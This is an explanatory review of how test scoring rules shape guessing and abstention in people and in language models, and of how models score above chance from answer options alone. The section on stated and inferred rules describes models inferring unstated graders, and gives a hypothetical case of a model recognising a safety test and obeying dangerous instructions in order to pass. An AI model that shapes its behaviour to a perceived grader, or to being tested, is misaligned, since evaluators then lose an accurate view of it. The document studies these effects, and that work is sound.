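# Do AI models infer how they are graded and adapt their answers?

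## How a scoring rule changes the best answer

A scoring rule sets the points a test gives for a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer. People taking a test have good reason to guess more when a wrong answer loses no points, and to leave more blanks when it loses many. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are also scored on their answers, first in training and later in tests that compare models. Researchers have begun to ask whether models adjust to the scoring rule too, and whether they do so even when nobody has told them what it is.

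Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, wrote a short quiz for teachers that includes the question "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" The options are Ouagadougou, Nouakchott, Douala and Cape Town. Suppose a test-taker thinks Ouagadougou is 60% likely to be right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the test-taker should answer, since a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, answering loses an average of 0.6 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3). Leaving the question blank is then the better choice, even though the test-taker's knowledge hasn't changed.

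### The threshold

The first of those rules is number-right scoring, which gives one point per correct answer and nothing for wrong answers or blanks. In work on language models it is usually called accuracy. Under this rule, an abstention (a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know") never scores higher than a guess. OpenAI's explainer *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a model that has no idea when somebody was born. Guessing "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance has none. More generally, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if abstaining always scores zero and at least one answer has some chance of being right, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes.

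Sixty years earlier, in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, Massengill and Shuford (1966) had also advised students never to skip a question. They imagined a student asking a mathematician for a test-taking strategy, and pointed out that the mathematician would first need to know the scoring system.

The second rule adds an error penalty, written L: the points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and no answer earns 0. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct. Answering gains 1 with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so

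expected score = p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when p − L(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + L) > L, and so to

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. The table shows how the rule applies to the test-taker who is 60% sure and to another who is 95% sure.

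| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 95% | Best choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.80 | abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | 0.50 | abstain |

### Charging for errors or paying for blanks

A test can create the same incentive without deducting points, by giving partial credit for blanks. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and a blank t, a test-taker whose answer has probability p of being correct earns p on average by answering, and so should answer when p exceeds t. If a blank earns 0.75, a person who is 60% sure should leave the question blank.

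Two steps convert this rule into the penalty rule. Subtracting t from every score leaves 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −t for an error. Dividing by 1 − t then gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). A reward of t for abstaining is therefore equivalent to an error penalty of L = t/(1 − t), because shifting all scores by the same amount and dividing them by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is best.

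Researchers have used all three versions. The prompts in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) offer a model +1 for a correct answer, −λ for an incorrect one and 0 for "ABSTAIN", where λ is the same as L. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the version that rewards abstaining, because they think people find it easier to follow. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the intermediate version. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, so the expected score is p − 0.85.

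The same choices are best under both versions, but the scores differ in size. At t = 0.9, a perfect answer beats a blank by a full point on the penalty scale and by only 0.1 on the reward scale, so the same replies can make a model look disastrous on one scale and only slightly weak on the other. The earlier preprint of the Kalai work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), mistakenly pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, which is the figure in the published version. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds, so someone who was 70% sure should answer if the penalty is 2 but leave a blank if it is 3.

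### Mild penalties and blind guessing

School exams that penalise errors have usually used much milder penalties. Formula scoring, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* would count as a precedent for its own proposal, subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. Frary gives the standard formula as the number right, minus the number wrong divided by one less than the number of options. A student with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test scores 25 − 12/4 = 22, regardless of how many questions were left blank.

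With k options, then, the error penalty is 1/(k − 1). A blind guess is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, and its expected score is

1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0.

The threshold is 1/k, or 25% on a four-option test, and any useful knowledge puts a test-taker above it. Frary meant Cape Town to be an obviously wrong option in the Burkina Faso question. Someone who can rule it out but knows nothing else has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly from the rest, so a guess is worth 1/3 − 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of a point on average. Over fifteen such questions, the expected gain is one and two-thirds points.

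*To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), a decision-theory analysis, concludes that under formula scoring, a rational test-taker who wants the highest expected score always does at least as well by answering as by omitting. Formula scoring therefore does not penalise guessing in the way many students suppose. The paper adds that this advice is less reliable for people who have other aims or who judge their own uncertainty poorly. Under the penalties of 3 and 9 in the table above, however, partial knowledge is often not enough to justify answering.

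### Knowing how sure to be

All of this assumes that the test-taker has a usable estimate of p. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being correct. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Suppose a test-taker feels 80% sure on a batch of questions but gets only 60% of them right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold for answering is 75%, so the test-taker answers, expecting to gain an average of 0.2 points per question, but actually loses an average of 0.6.

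That test-taker followed the rule and lost points by doing so. Moon defines threshold compliance as answering whenever one's own estimate of p is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise, so an overconfident model can comply perfectly. Conversely, a model that abstains from nearly everything may avoid heavy losses without having considered any probability.

Researchers can't observe p directly, but they can observe coverage, the share of questions that a model answers. If a compliant model's beliefs stay the same as the threshold rises, its coverage can't increase, and it can't decline a question at a threshold of 0.75 and then answer it at 0.9. A model that violates either condition isn't compliant, but meeting both doesn't prove that it is.

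The scoring rule can also change how models rank when they differ in coverage, the share of questions they answer. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 99% of them, getting 24% of all the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48%, with 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model's accuracy is two percentage points higher. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, the same replies would average −0.51 for the older model and −0.04 for the newer one. Any penalty above roughly 0.04 points would put the newer model ahead.

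### How models earn marks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, which changes the model according to scores on its own output. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a fairly simple version in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The model made sixteen attempts at each question. A program scored every attempt, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If four of the sixteen attempts at a maths problem were right, the model shifted towards whatever those four had in common, including any habits unrelated to the mathematics.

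Most of the scoring on reasoning problems followed fixed rules. A program checked final answers in mathematics against known solutions and ran code against test cases. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between set markers, and this counted for as much as being right. For more general requests, where no answer key exists, the team used reward models, which are separate models trained to predict what people would prefer.

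A grader is whatever assigns the score, whether an answer key, a program, a person or another model. Graders are used in both training and testing, but only training scores are used to change the model. Developers may still consider test scores when they decide which model to release. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term slightly more broadly to include automated monitors that watch a model while people are using it.

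### Stated rules and inferred ones

Some test questions state how errors and abstentions will be scored. Kalai and colleagues call this an open rubric. In a closed rubric, the scoring isn't mentioned, as is the case in most of the tests that developers report. Doing well under an open rubric is mainly a matter of following instructions, but this is harder than it sounds. According to Moon, the model must have abstention available as a reply, estimate its probability of being correct reasonably well, and apply the threshold to that estimate. A poor score alone doesn't show which of these the model failed to do.

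Inferring an unstated rule is a different ability. The model has to work from clues, such as a test file in the folder where it is writing code, or a question's resemblance to thousands it saw in training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. The definition excludes cases where the scenario supplies all the information about scoring, but it includes mistaken reasoning. For example, a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it must obey every instruction, including dangerous ones, to pass.

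A model may correctly infer how it is graded and still not change its answer, just as a student may know that an examiner likes long essays and still write a short one. Højmark and colleagues therefore reserve the term reward-seeking for behaviour that depends on what a model believes the grader rewards. They measure it by changing that belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too. They consider stating the grader's preference in the prompt a weaker test, because a capable model may suspect a trap and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

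A model that never leaves a blank may have worked out that blanks earn nothing. Or it may answer out of habit, because training made answers likelier than "I don't know", without any representation of a grader. The two kinds of model would give identical replies on an ordinary test, and much of the difficulty in this research comes from telling them apart.

Adaptation is easiest to look for in guessing, because the threshold determines when a guess is worth making. Hedging, which means giving an answer while expressing doubt in words or numbers, is harder to fit into the arithmetic. "Probably Ouagadougou" is neither a blank nor quite the same as "Ouagadougou", and its score depends on whether the grader takes "probably" into account. Answer format can also matter, even when the content is right. For example, a program that looks for the final answer inside a box may give no credit for a correct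 one written underneath it.

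## How examinees respond to scoring instructions

American schools adopted multiple-choice exams more than a century ago as a quicker alternative to essays, according to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods by Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023). Frary reports that scores were higher than on comparable short-answer tests, and that many educators thought students did not deserve marks gained by guessing. Test-makers responded with a "correction for guessing", now usually called formula scoring.

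Later researchers often cite a scoring method that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1919. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thurstone's formula as R + CW, where R is the number right, W is the number wrong, and C is a constant, usually negative, that sets the penalty for each wrong answer. Thurstone chose C to make the scores correlate as closely as possible with whatever the test was meant to predict, such as success in a job.

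The version that spread was based on the simpler assumption that a pupil either knew the answer or guessed at random among all the options, so the penalty only had to cancel the average gain from blind guessing. Pupils were simply told not to guess if they were unsure.

In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out that instructions not to guess were unfair to examinees who obeyed them. Guessing raises an examinee's score on average when they can rule out an option, as in the Burkina Faso question, so those who guessed anyway would tend to outscore equally knowledgeable students who followed the instructions. Davis proposed telling examinees to answer even on a hunch, and to omit a question only when they would be guessing wildly among all the choices. Frary reports that by 1988 almost all formula-scoring instructions gave some version of that advice.

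### Do people omit only blind guesses?

In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) called the assumption that people either know the answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". Lord instead assumed that the questions people leave blank under formula scoring are the ones they would have answered completely at random under number-right scoring, and that they give the same answers to all other questions under both rules.

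The student in the previous section who got 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-option test left 13 questions blank. Under number-right scoring, this student would guess on those 13 and get 2.6 of them right on average, for a total of 27.6. Multiplying by 5/4 and subtracting 12.5 gives 22, which is the student's formula score. Andrà and Magnano (2011) derive the general conversion in *Multiple-choice math tests* and conclude that if Lord is right, formula scoring is pointless, since it only rescales everyone's expected score.

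That is true on average, but Lord argued that luck makes individual scores vary. If many students each guessed blindly on 13 questions, some would get none right and others five. Leaving the questions blank removes that variation, so the formula score should be the more reliable measure whenever any student omits a question.

Researchers can test Lord's premise by asking examinees to answer the questions they left blank. If examinees could only have guessed blindly on those questions, their new answers should be right only as often as chance predicts. In 1977, Frary and L. H. Cross found that people did better than chance, by an amount related to their personalities. The same year, Rowley and Traub reported better-than-chance answers even on questions about which examinees believed they knew nothing. Angoff and Schrader disagreed in 1984 after comparing large, equivalent groups of examinees,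 but a 1986 reanalysis of their data found a success rate above chance in one phase of the study. The premise seems approximately right for some people and wrong for others, which is a problem for a scoring rule that is supposed to treat them alike.

### Changing the instructions

In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Instructions on Multiple-Choice Test Scores*, researchers randomly assigned 240 people to four combinations of instructions and scoring, then gave everyone the same two computerised tests. One rule made no correction for guessing, and another corrected only for the gains expected from random guessing. A third gave a small reward for each question left blank, and the fourth deducted more for an error than ordinary formula scoring does. The results mostly matched the researchers' prediction that the more a rule discouraged guessing, the more questions people would omit and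 the fewer right and wrong answers they would give.

People had therefore read the instructions and acted on them. The number of right answers also fell, so some of the additional blanks replaced answers that would have earned a point. The researchers had hoped that less guessing would make scores more reliable, but the expected differences in reliability did not appear.

Earlier work was no more encouraging. *Procedures in employment psychology* reports that two teams found scores less reliable when wrong answers were subtracted from right ones than when right answers were simply counted, while another researcher found that subtraction made scores more valid in four examinations out of five. Freeman's (1952) literature review, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, described the effect on validity of telling people to guess or not to guess as still "indeterminate".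 Frary suggests that results may be this weak because examinees are rarely totally ignorant, which leaves the rule little guessing to prevent, or because they guess blindly despite the rule.

### Blanks when guessing is free

Number-right scoring should be easier to follow, since the best policy is to answer every question. The Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American universities use in admissions, had switched to this rule shortly before October 1984. The instructions told examinees that there was no penalty for wrong answers and that they should guess when they didn't know. According to figures that Andrà and Magnano cite, only 44% answered every question, and 5%, or about 3,000 people, left at least 20 blank. On a test with five options per question, guessing at random on 20 questions would earn four points on average.

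In *Characteristics of Examinees Who Leave Questions Unanswered on the GRE General Test*, Grandy (1987) found that these people tended to be older and to have lower grades, and that their test scores were below average even after a correction for the guesses they hadn't made. Women, Black examinees, foreign citizens and people from less educated families were also more likely to leave blanks. So were people who had taken the GRE before, under the old instructions. Many claimed to have read and heard instructions not to guess. Grandy's survey suggests that the new rule confused them because it contradicted what they had learned earlier, so at least some of the blanks were probably a response to the old scoring rule.

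Examinees who guess blindly against the instructions are harder to count, because a blind guess looks the same on an answer sheet as a mistaken belief. Under formula scoring, a blind guess doesn't lower an examinee's expected score, so those who ignore the instructions have little reason to stop. According to the abstract of a 2004 paper by César Ávila and Rafael Torrubia, which covered 19 examinations that used the correction for guessing, people who were less sensitive to punishment or more sensitive to reward gave more wrong answers and left fewer blanks.

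### Why people hold back

Some examinees misunderstand the rule. Surveys cited by Frary confirm that people commonly and mistakenly expect random guessing to lower their score. Others may think guessing is dishonest. Andrà and Magnano describe this "moral" view among Italian educators, who see a guesser as taking marks from an equally skilled but more honest candidate. *Shut Up And Guess*, a forum post, describes a student who objected to guessing on principle when a true-or-false test penalised errors, then guessed freely on an exam without a penalty. The post's author suspected that the student's real reason was fear of losing points. Though only an anecdote, it shows why examinees' own explanations are weak evidence of their motives.

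Fear of losing points has a more formal treatment in prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. Under formula scoring, a student who can rule out only Cape Town in the Burkina Faso question gains 1/9 of a point on average by guessing. If lost points feel twice as important as gained ones, the same guess feels like an average loss:

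1/3 − 2/3 × (2 × 1/3) = −1/9.

The student leaves the question blank because loss aversion has, in effect, raised the threshold for answering from 25% to 40%. Risk aversion, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average, also raises the threshold.

Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, combine prospect theory with item response theory, the standard model of how the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. In their model, test-takers who know the scoring rule always lose more than they should from any penalty, and those averse to risk or loss lose the most. Two people with identical knowledge can therefore get different scores. Larger penalties also make the estimated scores more biased and more variable.

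Whether people see an outcome as a loss depends on how it is described. Researchers have compared promising a reward with threatening a penalty since at least 1969, when Traub, Hambleton and Singh tried both on a vocabulary test. *Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* cautions that rewarding blanks and penalizing errors can be arithmetically equivalent but are not necessarily equivalent for people who dislike risk.

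Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, asked people to imagine sitting various tests and to state how certain they would need to be before answering. Participants were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade, or when the wording of the rule made them think in terms of losses. A final experiment, with a task closer to a real test, gave the same result. Prospect theory predicts both this result and loss aversion, because it holds that people in a comfortable position avoid gambles that could lead to a loss but may gamble to escape a loss they already expect.

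However, expecting a low mark makes some people more cautious. In Ávila and Torrubia's second study, it led those who were highly sensitive to punishment to leave more questions blank. An average effect of framing can therefore hide opposite responses in different people.

### Women, men and blanks

If caution lowers scores, groups that differ in caution will score differently. In a field experiment with students published in 2020, Maria Paz Espinosa and Javier Gardeazabal found that under formula scoring women on average omitted more questions, got fewer right and received lower grades than men. The gap in scores was concentrated among the strongest students and depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scoring rule. *A study of gender-specific differences in online platform in medical education* (2026) cites Baldiga and Pekkarinen, who found that women leave more blanks than men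 when errors carry a penalty, despite comparable knowledge.

Medical schools have used questions that let examinees answer true or false, or abstain. *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations* examines 15 such exams on which men had done notably better. Women abstained on about 3% more of the questions and got about 3% fewer right, while the two groups gave similar proportions of wrong answers. The paper attributes the gap in correct answers directly to abstaining, which goes a little too far. If the women had answered those extra questions, they would presumably have got some wrong, so abstaining can account for the whole gap only if nearly all the missing answers would have been right. The exams were also chosen for their large gaps, so they are a poor guide to the usual size of the difference.

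*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, however, reports tests that penalised errors without putting women at a disadvantage. It also cites a study in which male university students did better than female students on questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, when there was no penalty. The difference was no longer significant when students also had to rate their confidence in each answer, which resembles a penalty.

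The question format may explain some of the disagreement. In elimination testing, students mark the options they believe are wrong, so they can earn credit for partial knowledge without having to choose a single answer. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* found that students left fewer questions blank under this method than under ordinary penalties. In an exam where women and men had differed in how many questions they left blank, elimination testing also significantly narrowed the gap. This would be expected if the original gap came from attitudes to risk, since elimination testing involves less risk.

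### Separating knowledge from caution

A question left blank can mean that a person didn't know the answer, didn't realise that they knew it, or realised that they probably knew it but didn't want to risk being wrong. An ordinary score doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Philip Higham separated them with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence, such as whether a faint spot on an X-ray is a tumour.

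Higham's procedure requires people to answer every question and put each answer in one of two columns. Answers in the "go for points" column earn points or penalties, while those in the "guess" column don't affect the score. The "guess" column takes the place of leaving a question blank, but the researcher can still see whether the answer was right.

Suppose a student gets 60 of 100 questions right and goes for points on 45 of the right answers (75%) and 10 of the 40 wrong ones (25%). The difference between the two rates reflects resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Resolution differs from calibration. A student who overstates each answer's probability of being right by 20 percentage points is badly calibrated but may still rank every right answer above every wrong one.

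A bolder student with the same knowledge and roughly the same resolution might submit 54 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. This difference in willingness to answer is known in signal detection theory as "response bias". The bolder student scores higher than the cautious one when the penalty is 1/3 (about 47 versus 42), but lower when it is 3 (−6 versus 15).

Researchers can calculate what share of questions a person should omit to get the highest score, given the person's knowledge and resolution (how well they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones). In an example from *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013), the test has two options per question and a one-point penalty for wrong answers. A student who would get half the questions right should omit 50% of the questions, while one with the same resolution who would get 85% right should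 omit 5%.

Real students omit too many questions. In an earlier classroom study by Higham and Arnold, psychology students omitted 25% of questions when the best rate was 10%, and the gap hardly narrowed over three exams. Those exams gave a quarter-point bonus for correct answers in the "guess" column, which may have tempted students to use that column. Arnold and colleagues dropped the bonus and ran three experiments with British undergraduates, each of whom took three general-knowledge tests.

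| Questions | Participants | Error penalty | Omitted | Best omission rate | Score per question | Score if all answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 24 | 1 | 32% | 12% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Two options | 48 | 1 | 24% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Four options | 48 | 1/3 | 27% | 9% | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers then told participants their best omission rate and had them move answers between the columns, without changing the answers, until they reached it. Average scores rose to 0.48 on the true-or-false tests and 0.61 on the two-option tests, both higher than if every answer had counted, but participants were no closer to the best rate by the third test. In the last experiment, half the participants had to apply the rate calculated from their first test to their second. On a third test without guidance, those participants omitted fewer questions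 than before, but still too many.

Arnold and colleagues take these results as evidence against the advice in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that a rational test-taker never loses by answering. They found that the two-option answers still in the "guess" column after feedback were right only 41% of the time, worse than a coin toss, so counting them would have lowered the score. But the other option was then right 59% of the time, and a rational test-taker who knew this would switch to it rather than leave a blank. The mathematical advice therefore still holds for people who judge their chances accurately. The experiment does show that people can reason their way to answers worse than blind guesses, and that they have some sense of which ones these are. However, the researchers used participants' actual results to work out the right number of answers to omit, and examinees don't have those results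 during an exam.

Higham had already applied the method to SAT questions in *No Special K!* (2007). Confidence ratings from those experiments fitted a continuous scale of certainty much better than an all-or-nothing division between knowing and guessing. Higham presented the method as an alternative to a similar framework by Morris Goldsmith and Asher Koriat, who divide answering into retrieving an answer, monitoring how likely it is to be right and deciding whether to report it. In their review, Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) add that people outside exams can also control their accuracy by giving a less precise answer.

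### Should tests penalise errors?

The strongest support for penalties comes from simulations. Espinosa and Gardeazabal (2010), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, found that the best penalty is relatively high. This penalty disadvantages people who avoid risk, but in their model the harm is small compared with the measurement error that guessing would add. Budescu and Bo reached the opposite conclusion from a similar model. Simulations alone are unlikely to settle the question, because the answer depends on how examinees are assumed to feel about risk and loss.

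Penalties also reward self-knowledge. When Arnold and colleagues ranked their participants by score, those with good resolution ranked higher when they could omit their optimal number of questions than when every answer counted, while those with poor resolution ranked lower. Whether this is a benefit depends on the purpose of the test. Knowing what they don't know may well help students decide what to study, but penalties also measure excessive caution, which probably predicts little of interest.

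Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, call formula scoring "irrational" because it fails to remove guessing and creates other problems. Number-right scoring at least allows the same simple advice for everyone, and examinees may guess blindly less often under it than its critics fear. At the University of Turin, Andrà and Magnano analysed four-option tests with no penalty for wrong answers, comparing statistical models with and without the assumption that even the weakest student has a 25% chance on every question. The assumption improved reliability for questions on Italian vocabulary and grammar, from 0.957 to 0.979, but reduced it slightly for both sets of mathematics questions. Students who miscalculate often find their wrong result among the options and choose it without guessing.

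However, *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* estimates that number-right scoring is efficient only on tests with more than about 80 questions. Formula scoring has a similar measurement error overall, and both rules give the wrong credit for blanks. In the paper's simulations, a test using either rule would need about 30% more questions to match the accuracy of one scored efficiently.

Frary would keep formula scoring for tests so rushed that many people don't finish, and for tests so hard that many have no basis for an answer but could still pass. In both cases, number-right scoring would encourage many blind guesses. Frary recommends number-right scoring for most classroom tests, and advises anyone who plans to use penalties repeatedly to find out first how many examinees skip questions they should have answered.

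## Test-wiseness in people and in models

Psychologists define test-wiseness as the ability to gain marks from the features of a test or test situation, independently of knowing the subject. For example, knowing when to guess can raise a student's score without further study. The definition comes from a 1965 paper by Millman, Bishop and Ebel, who also listed the strategies that test-wise people use. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) reprints their list, which has six groups of strategies. Four apply to any test, and the other two depend on who wrote the test or what it is for.

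| Strategy | Applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using time | Any test | Skip questions that resist a quick answer and mark them for later |
| Avoiding errors | Any test | Work out exactly what the question asks |
| Guessing | Any test | Always guess if only right answers count |
| Deduction | Any test | Reject two options if each implies the other |
| Considering intent | A particular examiner | Answer at the level of sophistication the examiner expects |
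| Using cues | A particular examiner | Notice whether the examiner tends to make right answers longer |

The full advice on guessing depends on the scoring rule and is the threshold rule stated without algebra. Considering the test writer's intent is a different skill. For example, a student who has read about curved space should still answer on a school geometry test that parallel lines never meet.

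### A question that gives itself away

The following question is about a fictional law, so nobody can know the answer.

The main purpose of the Harlow Grain Act was to

- A. abolition of all road tolls.
- B. always keep foreign ships out of every port.
- C. limit exports of grain in most years when the harvest was poor.
- D. never let a tenant sell livestock.

Option A doesn't fit the grammar of the sentence. B and D contain "always", "every" and "never", and sweeping statements are rarely true. A test-wise student would therefore choose C, which is the longest and most carefully qualified option and repeats the word "grain".

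All these cues appear in the checklist of flaws in *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, and real exams contain them too. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* reports grammatical clues in 15% of the multiple-choice questions from 46 examinations. The longest option was correct in 21%, but the longest of four options would be correct about 25% of the time by chance, so this figure suggests a flaw only if the reviewers counted just the questions where the correct answer was conspicuously long.

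### Measuring and teaching test-wiseness

Gibb used the same idea in 1964 to measure test-wiseness. The test's 70 questions look like difficult history questions, but people can answer them only by noticing one of seven kinds of cue. According to Nguyen, 92 college students without training averaged about 30 right answers, and a later group of 173 averaged about 24. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) reports higher averages (64% and 66%) on two versions of a shorter test, though only 39 entering medical students took it.

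People can learn some of these skills. In 1985, Samson combined the results of 24 studies of training in schools and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 63rd. Programmes of five to seven weeks produced a gain of 0.56, compared with 0.22 for those of a week or less. But most of the programmes taught general skills such as following directions, managing time and using answer sheets, and only some covered deduction or the use of cues. Gains from commercial coaching are even harder to interpret. Briggs defines SAT coaching as a mixture of content review, practice questions and test-taking strategies, so a coached student may just have learned more of the subject.

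There is less evidence for adults. In a 1996 study, Holden gave job applicants who had failed a clerical test two hours of training in cues and deduction, and found no sign that it helped. Nguyen suggests that the training may have been too short or the skills unsuited to the test. In an earlier dataset of Nguyen's, people who made more use of physical cues, such as the length of an option, did slightly worse on a cognitive ability test. Cues that work on a hastily written classroom quiz may be useless or misleading on a professionally edited exam.

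In 1985, Scruggs called it a "myth" that test-wiseness causes large errors in scores, arguing that researchers had confused statistically significant effects with important ones. The size of the effect depends on the subject. In 1974, Rowley gave students vocabulary and mathematics questions with and without answer options. After allowing for scores on the version without options, test-wiseness explained 7% of the variation in multiple-choice vocabulary scores and almost none in mathematics.

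Test-wiseness also overlaps with general reasoning. Nguyen points out that rejecting options known to be false takes some knowledge of the subject, which contradicts the claim that test-wiseness is independent of such knowledge. Rogers and Bateson tested 936 high school students and found that the test-wise ones took more academic courses and that their principals rated them as more talented. When Ferrell controlled for general mental ability, test-wiseness still explained between 16% and 28% of the variation in classroom exam scores. But the ability tests were also multiple-choice, so controlling for them may have removed some test-wiseness too.

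### Hiding the question from models

Gibb wrote questions about invented facts, so subject knowledge couldn't help. Researchers who study language models usually hide the question instead and show only the options. Similarly, in 1995 Powers and Leung gave people SAT reading questions without the passages. In the Harlow example, hiding the question would remove the repetition of "grain" but leave the other cues. A score well above the 25% expected from blind guessing suggests that the options contain clues to the answer.

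An early study of this kind, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), found that models significantly beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer in 11 of 12 comparisons. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. All 12 scored well above chance without seeing the questions, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark when the question was visible, but in only 15 when it was hidden.

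Training on the options alone can make the effect larger. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained this way scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions where chance is about 10%. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and gives ten options, accuracy was 51% without the image or the question. In *MedQA-MM* (2026), a trained predictor that saw the options and some information about their source, but no question or image, beat chance on every medical dataset. Knowing which answers are common helps much less. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports that choosing whichever option had most often been right in earlier questions scored 28%, compared with 25% for chance.

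A score above chance may also come from a preference for certain letters. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on a Ukrainian exam for prospective appeal judges. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time. Because A was right slightly more often than the other letters, this preference alone would produce a score of 28.7%, almost all of the model's 29.2%.

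Ovcharov had already tried to remove questions whose answers could be guessed from the options. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options for each question eight times, in shuffled orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. The table shows how several models scored on the remaining 8,128 of 11,990 questions, and what each model would have scored from its letter preferences alone.

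| Model | Correct without the question | Expected from letter preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% |

The filter worked against Haiku but not against stronger models. Most of the other models Ovcharov tested scored close to what their letter preferences alone would give them.

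### What the models use

Balepur and colleagues examined 180 reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before answering, to find out how models choose answers. They found five strategies: recalling facts about the options, eliminating false ones, looking for patterns, guessing the missing question, and relying on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it looked "messier" than the other numbers.

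One model was given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. It considered aluminum because that was the only metal, and trees because they were the only renewable resource. It chose trees, reasoning that a question about renewable resources was more likely to appear on a test.

When models guessed the missing question on ARC, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where they answered correctly and only 9% of the cases where they answered wrongly. This fits the idea that models reconstruct the question and then answer it. However, a model that chose its answer for some other reason and then made up a question to fit would often arrive at the same question, so the match doesn't show whether the question or the answer came first.

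The traces may also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including planting duplicate or nonsensical options in questions that models had answered correctly. The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. The researchers still treat the traces as only "soft evidence".

Ovcharov ruled out some simpler explanations for the results on the judges' exam. Choosing the longest option would score 27.8%, and searching for the options' wording in Ukrainian legislation would score 12.8%, partly because the search often failed to single out an option. Memory of the published exam didn't seem to explain the results either. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 could sometimes reproduce a hidden wrong option almost word for word, but they did no better on those questions than on others.

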